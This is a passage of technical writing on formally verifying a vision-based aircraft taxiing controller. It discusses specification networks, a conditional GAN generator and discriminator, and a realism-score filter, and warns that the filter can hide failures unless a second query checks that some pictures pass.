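The requirement now refers to the state directly and to the picture through g. The query has two specification networks, G and g, and the generator appears only once because C and g take the same o as input. g may behave differently on generated pictures than on real ones, so it should be tested on both. Katz and colleagues made this comparison for the controller and found similar errors on both.

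The cGAN benchmark in the 2026 competition already has such a graph, with the distance-estimating discriminator in place of g. According to Ladner and colleagues, the discriminator also outputs a score for how real the picture looks, which the property doesn't use. A minimum for this score could be added to the "if" part to exclude badly drawn pictures. For taxiing, this might have replaced the cut from ±1 to ±0.8.

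Such a filter can also hide failures, as a detector that never fires does. If the generator draws every picture badly for some states, none will pass the filter, so each cell needs a second query that looks for at least one picture that passes.
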